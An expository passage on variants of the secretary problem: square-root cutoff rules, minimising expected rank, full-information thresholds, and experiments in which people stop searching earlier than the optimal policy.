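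Zhao (2019), in *An Asymptotic Analysis on Generalized Secretary Problem*, proves a related result for rewards that depend on an option's relative position in the ranking. If the reward is bounded and falls smoothly from the top, the best cutoff grows no faster than √n. Zhao suggests that the √n rule is also sensible for normally distributed values, because extreme values are rare. With 10,000 options, however, the rule's cutoff of 100 gives a choice about 2.8 standard deviations above the average, compared with 3.1 for a cutoff of 700 and 2.3 for the 37% rule.

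Aiming for any of the top few options, instead of only the best, shortens the search much less. Zhao proves that the cutoff is still a fixed share of n. Demers gives the policy for someone who wants any of the best three and can see relative ranks. With many options, this person should pass over the first 34%, then take any option that is the best so far. After 59%, the second-best so far is also acceptable, and after 77%, so is the third-best. The search covers 66% of the options on average, compared with 74% for someone who wants only the best.

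### Minimising the expected rank

Another goal is to minimize the expected rank of the chosen option, where the best option has rank 1 and the worst has rank n. If the decision-maker learns only whether each option is the best so far, this is almost the same problem as Bearden's. Blanc and colleagues treat it as a choice among options worth 1, 2, 3 and so on up to n, and again find a cutoff close to √n. With 100 options, the chosen option's average rank is 9.6 if the decision-maker passes over the first 9 options and 20 if they pass over the first 37.

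A decision-maker who uses full relative ranks can do much better. Chow, Moriguti, Robbins and Samuels showed in 1964 that the lowest possible expected rank approaches about 3.87 as n grows, so with a million options the average choice is still around the fourth-best. Their policy passes over the first 26% of the options, then accepts any that is the best so far. After 45% it also accepts the second-best so far, after 56% the third-best, and lower ranks as the end approaches. By gradually lowering the standard, the decision-maker avoids being left with a random last option.

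With uniform values, an option of overall rank k is worth 1 − k/(n + 1) on average, so minimising expected rank also maximises expected value. A decision-maker who has 100 options and uses full relative ranks can therefore expect a value of about 0.96, compared with 0.905 under Bearden's rule. Full ranks do not improve the 37% rule, because an option that is only second-best so far cannot be the best overall. So if the decision-maker sees relative ranks, changing the goal from PCS to expected value shortens the initial waiting period from 37% to about 26% of the options when there are many of them. The much larger drop, to √n options, occurs only when the decision-maker cannot tell a close second from a poor option.

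### When the decision-maker sees the values

Gilbert and Mosteller (1966) solved the version in which the decision-maker knows the distribution of values and sees the value of each option, so they don't need to pass over options just to learn what a good one looks like. To maximise PCS, the decision-maker accepts the first option that is the best so far and exceeds a threshold that falls over time. For uniformly distributed values with m options still to come, the threshold is about 1 − 0.80/m when m is large. The chance of getting the best option falls as n grows, but never below 58%.

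That figure is the same for every continuous distribution, but the thresholds that maximise expected value depend on the scale of the values. For uniform values, Moser found them in 1956 by working backwards. If A is the expected value of continuing with m options left, then the expected value with m + 1 left is

A · A + (1 − A) · (1 + A)/2 = (1 + A²)/2.

The first term covers the case where the next option is worth less than A and the decision-maker rejects it, and the second covers the case where it is worth more and the decision-maker accepts it. The expected value is ½ with one option left, and the formula then gives 0.625 with two left and 0.695 with three. With 100 options left, the expected value is about 0.981.

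The thresholds for maximising PCS are stricter than those for maximising expected value. With 50 options left, someone who wants the best should hold out for about 0.984, while someone who wants a high value should accept anything above 0.964. The two policies also treat past rejections differently. Suppose a decision-maker rejected an option worth 0.95 early on and now sees one worth 0.90, with three left. Someone maximising expected value should take it, because continuing yields only 0.695 on average, but someone maximising PCS should reject it because it can't be the best, even though the chance that any of the last three will beat 0.95 is only 14%. Demers calculates that, in a large problem, someone following the PCS policy sees every option without finding an acceptable one about 20% of the time.

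The average number of options seen, out of 100, depends on both the goal and the information.

| Goal | Sees only whether each option is the best so far | Sees the values |
|---|---|---|
| Highest PCS | 74 | 58 |
| Highest expected value | 31 | 35 |

### When people stop early

In a 1997 experiment, Seale and Rapoport gave people the original secretary problem and found that they tended to stop sooner than the 37% rule recommends. Bearden suspects the unusual all-or-nothing reward may be responsible. A trader who tries to sell at the highest price of the day still values a price slightly below it, and participants may likewise value options that are nearly the best.

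If the experimenter pays only for the best option, stopping early lowers the chance of being paid, but often only slightly. Passing over the first 20 of 100 options instead of the first 37 lowers the chance of success from 37.1% to 32.6%. In hiring, if applicants' values were uniformly distributed, the same change would raise the mean value of the person hired from 0.802 to 0.876. By Bearden's standard, passing over 20 applicants would still be too many.

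People also stop early when second-best options earn a reward, so the reward can't be the whole explanation. Bearden, Rapoport and Murphy (2006), in *Sequential Observation and Selection with Rank-Dependent Payoffs*, studied rewards that depended on the chosen option's rank, and Zhao cites their work as evidence of early stopping. In *When to stop*, an experiment in which the options' values mattered, participants' acceptance thresholds were mostly too low, especially when many options remained, though some people searched for too long. The benchmark assumed risk-neutral participants, but a risk-averse person has a reason to accept a good option sooner.

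Practice can also bring people close to the best policy for PCS. *Learning When to Stop Searching* (Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues, 2019) reports an online game in which 6,537 players opened boxes of money one at a time and won only if they stopped at the box with the most. Each player had either 7 or 15 boxes per game, and the amounts came from a distribution that players could learn only by playing repeatedly. After a few games, the players' estimated thresholds for stopping were close to the optimal ones.

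The size of a mistake did not matter in the game. In one version with 15 boxes, the best box held nearly $100 million, on average only about $80,000 more than the second-best. In another, the average gap was $14.5 million. A player who kept the money would have much less reason to hold out for the best box in the first version than in the second.

Even someone who wants only the best may be right to stop early if searching is costly. Suppose there are 100 options and looking at each one costs 0.5% of the prize for finding the best. The 37% rule wins 37% of the prize on average, but it looks at about 74 options on average, which costs about as much, so the search gains almost nothing. The best cutoff is about 13 options, which leaves an average gain of 7% of the prize.
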